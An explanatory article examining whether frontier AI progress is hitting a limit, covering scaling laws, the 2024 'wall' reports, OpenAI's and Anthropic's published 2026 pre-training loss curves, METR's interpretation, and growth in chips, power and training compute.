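# Is frontier AI progress hitting limits? The evidence, and how forecasts and prediction markets have responded

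## What it would mean for AI progress to hit a limit

Progress in artificial intelligence since about 2020 has come largely from scale, which means training each generation of models with more computation and more data. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that first learn to predict text and then learn to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time, and a small number of American and Chinese companies build them.

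Since 2022, researchers, journalists and investors have periodically argued that this approach is reaching its limit, and that adding much more computing power ("compute") will soon bring little or no improvement. The argument was most prominent in late 2024 and again after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It is hard to assess because people use "wall" to mean different things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another.

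### Where the compute goes

Developers spend compute at three points in a model's life. The first is pre-training, in which the model processes a very large body of text and code. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

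Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Inference is the use of the finished model. Its parameters no longer change, but the developer can still use more compute on each answer by letting the model write a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. Reasoning models depend on both RL and inference compute, because RL trains them to write out long reasoning, which then takes compute every time they answer. The first public reasoning models came out in September 2024, so earlier arguments about limits are almost entirely about pre-training.

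A company pays for pre-training and RL once per model, however many people use it, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. A limit on what pre-training can deliver would not necessarily limit what RL or inference can deliver.

### The scaling law

Pre-training is where the idea of a predictable return on compute began. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improved in a regular way as they grew. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the regularity held for models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and for datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. A formula that describes such a pattern is a scaling law. A common form is:

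L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the pre-training loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in text it had not seen. Lower is better. C is the compute used for pre-training, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is never fully predictable (many words could follow "she opened the door and saw a"). A is a constant that sets the size of the reducible part of the loss, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, A and a by training a series of models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses.

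If a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. In an invented example where E is 1.70 and the reducible part is 0.50, the total loss is 2.20. Three successive tenfold increases in compute lower the reducible part to 0.446, 0.397 and 0.354, which are reductions of 0.054, 0.049 and 0.043. Each reduction is a little smaller than the one before and takes ten times as much compute, so the improvement per unit of compute falls about elevenfold from one step to the next. Halving the reducible part would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times.

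Diminishing returns follow from the formula itself. They were present in 2020, when nobody spoke of a wall, and the law predicts that each tenfold increase in input will reduce loss by less than the one before. A wall would be a departure from that trend, after which more input yields almost no improvement. On a plot of the logarithm of L − E against the logarithm of C, the law is a straight line sloping down at rate a, and a wall would appear as points that sit above the line and drift further from it. E has to be subtracted because total loss flattens as it nears E even when the law holds perfectly. Since E is itself an estimate, a careless reader can mistake this flattening for a wall.

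The formula includes only compute, but compute is used both to train a larger model and to train it on more text, and the curve holds only if the two grow together. The 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that the best use of four times the compute is to double both the size of the model and the amount of text. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text, which developers would have to find or produce.

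The other complication is that the curve moves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because the training texts differed. Over the period, better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, far fewer than frontier runs use, so the exact figures may not hold at larger scales. Still, the formula describes one method at one time, and a developer can reach a lower loss either by using more compute to move along the curve or by finding a better curve.

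### Four claims that share one word

*Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reasons its author had earlier given for expecting a slowdown: marginal improvement since GPT-4, rumours from inside the laboratories, a shortage of good training data, possible intrinsic limits to next-word prediction, and benchmarks that do not measure what people care about. Each concern is reasonable, but a list like this contains at least four separate claims, and some could be true while others are false.

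One claim is that returns per unit of compute are falling, which requires showing only that each equal gain takes more compute than the last. In an example from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written computer programs from about 65% to about 75%. On the same trend, a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. Yet record pass rates had already exceeded these projections by the time CSET published them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. Returns nearly always fall for a fixed method, so falling returns are weak evidence about the future of a field that keeps changing its methods.

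A much stronger claim is that the trend has broken. Showing this would require a series of large models whose loss is worse than the curve fitted to smaller models predicts, with the gap widening as scale increases. A single disappointing model is weak evidence, since training runs go wrong for ordinary reasons such as faulty code or badly chosen data. Making the same claim about abilities instead of loss would require a lasting slowdown in improvement on some broad measure, over many releases and from more than one company.

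Others mean that the inputs are running out. The relevant evidence is the growth of compute, data and budgets, since the scaling curve could hold even if nobody could afford to train the next, larger model. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times more compute than a celebrated model of 2012, which is growth of about fivefold a year. CSET judged that such growth could not last long, given the cost of training and the limited supply of AI chips. Time can be a constraint as well as money. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that every further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result. A shortage of inputs would slow progress without stopping it. It can also break the scaling trend, because if new text runs out and developers keep adding compute, the loss will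 start to exceed what the curve predicts.

Finally, some people mean that better models are no longer more useful. Evidence for this would be that people do no better work with the newer model than with the older one, or will not pay more for it, across tasks that leave room for improvement. Loss curves and chip shipments cannot settle the question. Neither can benchmarks that every model nearly aces, because their scores would stay flat whether or not newer models were more useful.

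A model's loss can fall without the model becoming more useful, because it might get better at predicting text in ways nobody cares about. But small gains can also compound. If a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will finish without an error in about 13% of attempts. Halving the error rate to 1% per step raises that to about 37%. Someone who sees only a modest improvement on one measure may therefore sincerely report that progress has hit a limit, even though the improvement on another measure is large.

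### Who has made the claim, and when

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus, and people have used the phrase in the debate ever since. Deep learning is the use of many-layered neural networks, the technique behind all language models. Marcus granted that scaling had improved word prediction but denied that this amounted to comprehension, which is an argument about what the loss measures. He also noted that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever", and compared them with Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips that arguably slowed. He thought the field might already be meeting its limits, because in studies of models larger than GPT-3, scaling had begun to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with older, rule-based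 methods of manipulating symbols.

Marcus's point about observations is sound, and it applies to every trend line on AI progress, including those that favour rapid progress. His evidence of faltering was weaker, since it came from a few months of research on a few measures, and he hedged it ("may already be", "perhaps"). Readers mostly remembered the essay's title, but in a later interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Marcus described the essay as an explanation of why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). That claim is about where scaling ultimately leads, so many years of steady improvement would not refute it.

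In November 2024, The Information and Reuters reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting less than they had hoped from larger pre-training runs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and for years a leading advocate of scale, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". He added that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", which fits poorly with the idea that progress has hit a wall. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm that quoted part of the interview, concluded that an exponential had turned into something like an S-curve, on which each addition of data and compute yields a smaller gain. But the scaling law implies smaller gains at every point, so the claim of an S-curve requires further evidence that gains are shrinking faster than the law implies. DeepLearning.AI's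 article noted that the companies were meanwhile moving their effort from pre-training to fine-tuning and multi-step inference.

Expectations for GPT-5 were high, and when it was released in August 2025, many commentators took their disappointment as a sign that progress had stalled. That November, Sutskever returned to the subject in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He now dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and said the field was going back to an "age of research", but with far bigger computers. His claim was mainly about method. He argued that more of the same recipe would not be transformative and that the next advances would need new ideas.

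The most institutional version so far appeared on 10 November 2026, in the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project in which an expert panel assesses the state of the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reprints the report's 12 main conclusions. The first attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling, then states that "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints", which is "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute".

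Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives the panel's reasons: developers are running out of fresh, good-quality data, and the computing power needed for a frontier model has become too expensive. Wooldridge and his colleagues expect further advances to come from cleverer algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. Constantin's headline is much stronger than the panel's findings, which describe a shortage of inputs and a change in where developers use compute. None of the panel's 12 conclusions concerns a break in the loss curve.

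The panel also did not think that progress had slowed. In its last conclusion, it calls the pace of the previous five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. It does write that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the economic effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. This is the closest it comes to the claim about usefulness, but it is comparing AI's benefits with an enormous investment, while that claim compares new models with old ones. The panel also says that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development.

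The study's history is a reason for caution about anyone's sense of where the limits lie. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a page announcing Wooldridge's talk on the report, ends with the 2021 panel's predictions and the question of why insiders in the field underestimated how far scaling would go.

Prediction markets are one way to check such judgements. People trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. People use these markets to track AI progress because a contract on a particular score by a particular date is more precise than the claim that "progress is slowing", and traders lose money if they are wrong. The price history also shows how opinion changed with each new model.

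## What the laboratories' own loss curves show about pre-training

Testing whether the scaling trend has broken requires pre-training loss figures, which the leading laboratories almost never published before November 2026. Outsiders argued instead from leaks, benchmark scores and their impressions of each new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released loss figures that go back to 2022 and 2023, so readers can now compare the claims made in late 2024 with measurements.

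### The reports of November 2024

The most specific leak concerned Orion, the model OpenAI was training to succeed GPT-4. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarises press accounts in which anonymous employees said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but finished with a far smaller lead over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Some of its training text was synthetic, written by other models, and employees thought this had made Orion too similar to its predecessors. Google staff said the next Gemini was improving more slowly than they had expected, despite more data and compute. At Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule, and people inside the company said it was not as good as it should have been for its size and cost.

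The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disputed claims that progress was hitting a limit. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote, "There is no wall." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company saw no evidence of levelling off, but added that progress could stop at any time.

Outsiders could not decide between these accounts because they did not know the models' losses, the losses the companies had expected, or how much compute Orion had taken. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. If Orion was a smaller step up in compute, it would have brought a smaller gain than GPT-3 or GPT-4 did, even on an unbroken scaling curve.

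OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. But according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, OpenAI's researchers judged their pre-training mainly by loss on text kept out of the training data, in particular OpenAI's own code. They had moved away from public benchmarks because a model trained on the internet has often seen the questions, or close variants of them, before. OpenAI's code was a good test because no model could have memorised it from the web, but nobody outside the company could run that test.

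OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the model used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, so its reception was not evidence about what a larger pre-training run would achieve.

### OpenAI's loss data

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own measurements of pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's internal code. The loss is measured on the base model, which is the network after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor of text on a very large body of data, so developers should track how good their predictors are and base shared safety limits partly on the result.

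overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the announcement, gives rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology publication, gives exact values for several later models. The last column of the table converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability |
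|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | about 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | about 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to all N correct tokens, which is the Nth root of their product. It equals e^(−L), where L is the loss, so a loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40% and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. The probabilities vary from token to token. If the model gives one correct token 80% and the next one 20%, the geometric mean is 40% and the loss is about 0.92.

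The gain of seven percentage points over almost four years applies to every token, so it compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 3.3 million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does (e^(0.15 × 100)). Compressing code takes about 1.10 bits per token with the better model and 1.31 with the older one, which makes the compressed file a sixth smaller.

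The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was the exception, which Mowshowitz attributes to its size. The decline resumed with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 the loss of OpenAI's best released model was about 0.14 below the plateau.

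The plateau reflects fewer separate pre-training runs than it seems to. OpenAI built o1, its first reasoning model, on GPT-4o, so the two have the same loss. Similar losses across models can mean either that OpenAI kept trying to lower the loss and failed, or that it kept reusing existing base models. GPT-4.5, the one clearly larger model of the period, did achieve a lower loss.

### METR's fit and its cautions

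Two days later, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate and takes about one year at the later rate.

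The evidence that the pace changed is firmer than the estimate that it rose sevenfold. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The data cover only 13 models, at most a handful of which came out after the breakpoint. The slower trend line also averages the large step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the flat period after it, so starting the series at GPT-4 would make the earlier trend slower and the acceleration larger.

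Comparing only the best model at each date shows a smaller acceleration. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, and Mowshowitz reads GPT-5.5, one of the models after the breakpoint, as about level with it. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI's main line of models to a loss it had reached before. Loss fell by 0.115 in the 21 months from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 0.066 a year, compared with about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. That is nearly a fourfold acceleration, at the low end of METR's range.

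METR also cautions that two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index, show no break at the same time. Both combine many benchmarks, and both should have bent upwards early in 2026 if loss were all that mattered. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that three METR researchers put forward on 5 December. Models differ in how well their base networks predict text and in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning, to reach an answer. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as they need. If OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mostly from better use of output, and its progress in 2026 more from better prediction, the loss curve would bend sharply while the indices kept rising at a similar pace.

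The hypothesis fits Pachocki's report that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the measure. It also fits OpenAI's release history, since loss was flat in the years when reasoning models arrived. But it was proposed to explain a discrepancy that METR had already seen, so it will be more convincing if it correctly predicts the relation between loss and capability in later models.

### Anthropic's curve

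Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing the loss curve for its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Three successive Sonnet models, released from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of about 0.279. In 2026, losses ranged from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. By November, Anthropic also had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.225, the most capable one it was using internally.

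*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Claude's and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss curves are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude's lower loss, 0.237 compared with 0.761, therefore does not mean that it predicts text far better. Some text is easier to predict than other text, and the choice of unit can change the loss several times over. For example, a model with a loss of 0.92 per token has a loss of 0.23 per character if its tokens average four characters.

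机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as plunging in 2026, but the published values only partly support this. Loss fell by 0.063 in the roughly three years from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or 0.020 a year. It fell by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, or 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. But this compares an unreleased model with released ones, and the fall from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 was only about half as large, at 0.013. These rates are calculated from end points only, and a fit through every model could give a different answer. In an update to its post, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also appeared to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It suggested that the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's curve had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

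Anthropic had its own flat stretch. The three Sonnet models with equal loss span the months when reporters were hearing about disappointing results. But here too, equal loss may mean only that the company was getting more out of pre-training it had already done.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

The most ordinary explanation for METR's breakpoint is that two years of postponed work arrived at once. gw, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. A model codenamed Spud followed in roughly March 2026, close to the breakpoint. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pre-training behind GPT-6.2, and outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months.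 That would have left time to fix the earlier problems, apply the accumulated research and then use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

This account is worth taking seriously partly because others had given most of it beforehand. Transformer argued in 2025 that pre-training had paused, not ended, because OpenAI lacked the chips for a much larger run and because reasoning was, for the time being, a cheaper way to improve models. It reported that researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier trend and use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Anyone who believed that scaling had stopped working would not have expected the loss to fall as it did.

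The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves also favours this explanation. A backlog should produce a sharp break at a company that had fallen behind its own trend and a weaker break, or none, at a company that had not, and the two curves differ in this way. If gw is right, the rate of 0.156 a year is a poor guide to the future, because a company can clear a backlog only once. The average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which includes both the pause and the recovery, is about 0.04 a year.

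Better algorithms must also have played a part, at least at Anthropic. On the day of Kaplan's post, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records for capability. Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed a pre-training run of 10^27 operations, more than ten times as many, to keep up the old GPT trend. Kaplan concludes that algorithms have improved so rapidly that the size of a training run is now a poor indicator of what the model can do. Compute still matters, and Anthropic uses a great deal of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the company lowered its loss without the enormous single runs that many outsiders had assumed. OpenAI's chart comes with no equivalent disclosure, so outsiders can't tell how much of its improvement came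 from larger runs.

A third possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up research. Kaplan expects rising research productivity to matter, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a run. The loss curves offer little direct evidence on AI's contribution, because an improved training method lowers loss by the same amount whether a person or a model thought of it. Anthropic also uses its strongest models internally, so if AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's steep fall, Anthropic's curve should show a clearer break than the one METR found. AI assistance could still be contributing at both companies, and unlike a backlog, it would not run out after one or two models.

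The next few models would normally help to separate these explanations, since a backlog implies a slowdown and AI-assisted research does not. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027, and expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from the internal model's loss of 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at METR's recent rate, or about a year and a half at the pre-2026 rate. However, safety policy may make the result harder to interpret. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they can better monitor and understand their models, and Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training its next frontier model for at least six weeks. A flat curve in 2027 could therefore reflect a decision to wait, and would not by itself be evidence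 of a technical limit.

### Whether the pattern is an artefact

Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o's had about 200,000. A larger vocabulary generally divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a passage now takes 5% fewer tokens, for example, a loss of 0.904 per new token corresponds to 0.859 per old token. An uncorrected chart would therefore hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the plateau look flatter and the later acceleration more dramatic than they were. The change of tokenizer could not explain the fall within 2026, unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

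Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. He points out that the test material is code. Developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the models' loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on text in general. This is a good objection, because the extra training on code would produce a steep fall in the same period that coding became the laboratories' main commercial interest.

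*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Vladimir Ivanov, provides a partial test. It measures the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The tests cover code, web text and miscellaneous material, use only text more recent than the models' training data, and correct for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of results agreed closely, although individual datasets within each set agreed less well. On this evidence, code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general. But the models vary so much in size that the large ones would beat the small ones on any kind of text, and this alone would make the results agree. Ord's objection is about a gradual shift within one company's models, which is harder to detect in such a sample. To settle it,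 OpenAI would need to publish the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small. But all 13 models were tested on the same sample, so an unusually easy or difficult passage affects all of them, and much of the error cancels out when comparing two models. The choice of sample might partly explain a gap of 0.03 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, though a gap of 0.14 is much harder to explain that way. Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact. Anthropic's data point in the same direction, since its loss also reached new lows in 2026 on a different test set.

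Other objections concern loss as a measure of progress more than the accuracy of this chart. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges: the values are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to tests of particular abilities, they miss advances outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. They add that developers could manipulate the loss. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Kaplan gives more realistic examples, such as changing how training winds down, which can make the loss look worse without harming the finished product.

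Such manipulation is mainly a problem when loss is used as a legal or voluntary limit, and OpenAI had no such limit to evade when it trained these 13 models. Still, if ordinary training choices can change loss without changing ability, a small part of any movement on the chart may have no practical meaning. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

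Ivanov also estimated that, at constant loss, the open models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half the pace of the best open models overall. The leading closed models may differ, but models can clearly improve substantially while loss plateaus, with much of the improvement coming from reinforcement learning.

### Why a chart against time cannot show returns to compute

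Both companies plotted loss against date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's chart but asks for the same data plotted against the number of training operations. Without that plot, readers can't tell whether a fall in loss came from a larger run, a better method or both. Nor can they tell whether a plateau means that more compute stopped helping or that the company stopped adding it.

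The scaling formula, with an exponent of 0.05, gives a rough estimate of how much more compute a fixed method would need to go from o3's loss of 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. The estimate depends on the irreducible loss. If that were zero, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much compute. If it were 0.5, the reducible part would have shrunk from 0.402 to 0.261, and OpenAI would have needed about 5,600 times as much. A larger exponent would lower both figures. The irreducible loss is certainly above zero, and the higher it is, the less plausible it is that additional hardware alone produced the improvement. But the chart shows neither the compute nor the irreducible loss, so readers cannot use it to calculate the return on each additional unit of compute.

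The same gap makes it hard to judge GPT-4.5. Suppose it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 with an unchanged method. With an exponent of 0.05 and an irreducible loss of 0.6, the formula predicts a loss of 0.876, the value OpenAI measured. With an irreducible loss of 0.3, it predicts 0.844, and GPT-4.5 would have fallen well short of the trend. The measured loss could therefore reflect either normal diminishing returns or a departure from the trend. OpenAI's researchers presumably know which, because they can fit the curve to their own smaller models.

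### The 2024 claim in hindsight

The November 2024 reports hold up well as a description of OpenAI at the time. Base-model loss had barely moved since GPT-4, and Orion's loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The employees who told reporters that gains had shrunk were right. The data do not support the stronger claim that more compute had almost stopped lowering loss. Orion, the one large attempt of the period, had the lowest loss OpenAI had recorded up to then, and nothing published shows that its loss was higher than the scaling curve predicted. But OpenAI did not have a model whose lower loss justified its cost while reasoning offered a cheaper way to improve.

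The claim failed as a forecast. Within two years OpenAI had lowered its loss by about four times as much as Orion had, and the loss of Anthropic's released models had fallen from 0.279 to 0.237. Those who expected pre-training to stay flat had judged what large attempts could achieve from a period with few of them. Altman's denial of a wall was the better prediction, although OpenAI's own loss curve provided little evidence for it, public or private, when he wrote it. Google, the third company in the 2024 reports, had published no comparable curve by early December 2026.

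## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

A steady trend in AI capability needs inputs that multiply every year. Under the scaling law, multiplying compute by a factor g each year multiplies the reducible part of the loss by g^(−a). With an exponent a of 0.05, fivefold annual growth in compute cuts the reducible loss by 7.7% a year, and 2.5-fold growth cuts it by 4.5%. If a developer instead adds the same amount of compute every year, going from one unit to two, three and four, the annual cuts are 3.4%, 2.0% and 1.4%. Progress slows in this last case, even though the scaling law still holds exactly, because compute no longer grows by a constant factor.

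Better methods can make up for some of the missing compute. If researchers also cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of h each year, the yearly factor becomes (g × h)^(−a), and the pace of progress is proportional to ln g + ln h. How much a shortage of chips, text or money would slow progress therefore depends on how fast efficiency can improve without them.

### Chips and power

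The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, though more slowly than in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

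The 2.5-fold figure covers new chips only. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total stock of AI computing power has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After a surge in sales like that of 2023, the total grows at a faster rate than yearly sales for a while, and then the two rates converge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate even without a new shortage.

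The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a time if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If those five started with half and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it in about 18 months.

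Individual training runs seem to have fallen behind their trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For some time, the largest run it knew of was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations. Our World in Data now gives the highest estimate as about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. That is 1.9 times as much as Grok 4 after 14 months, while fivefold annual growth would have given 6.5 times as much. Larger runs may be missing, because about half the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. But slower growth would fit Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train.

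A lack of large data centres does not seem to be the reason. The largest in the same Epoch AI overview is the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the site could perform 2.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, about two and a half times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers also use their chips for other work, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

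New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York state. The power needed to train notable models doubles roughly every year, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). That is slower than the growth in compute, partly because newer chips do more computation per watt, but it is still very fast for an electricity grid.

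Few forecasts give a date for when power or chip supply will limit training. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip supply as the tightest constraints. That is about 210 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, and reaching it by the end of 2030 would require compute to grow roughly 3.5-fold a year. If they are right, physical limits allow several more years of rapid growth, though slower than the earlier rate of fivefold a year.

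Shortages could still appear sooner. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC's customers were still asking for more. On his personal blog, Martin Alderson says he expects shortages to worsen through 2026 and 2027 and ease in 2028, when many new chip factories open. He cites constraints on power, memory and construction labour as well as processors, and notes that the price of one type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. His forecast is an informed guess based on prices and on limits AI companies had placed on their customers.

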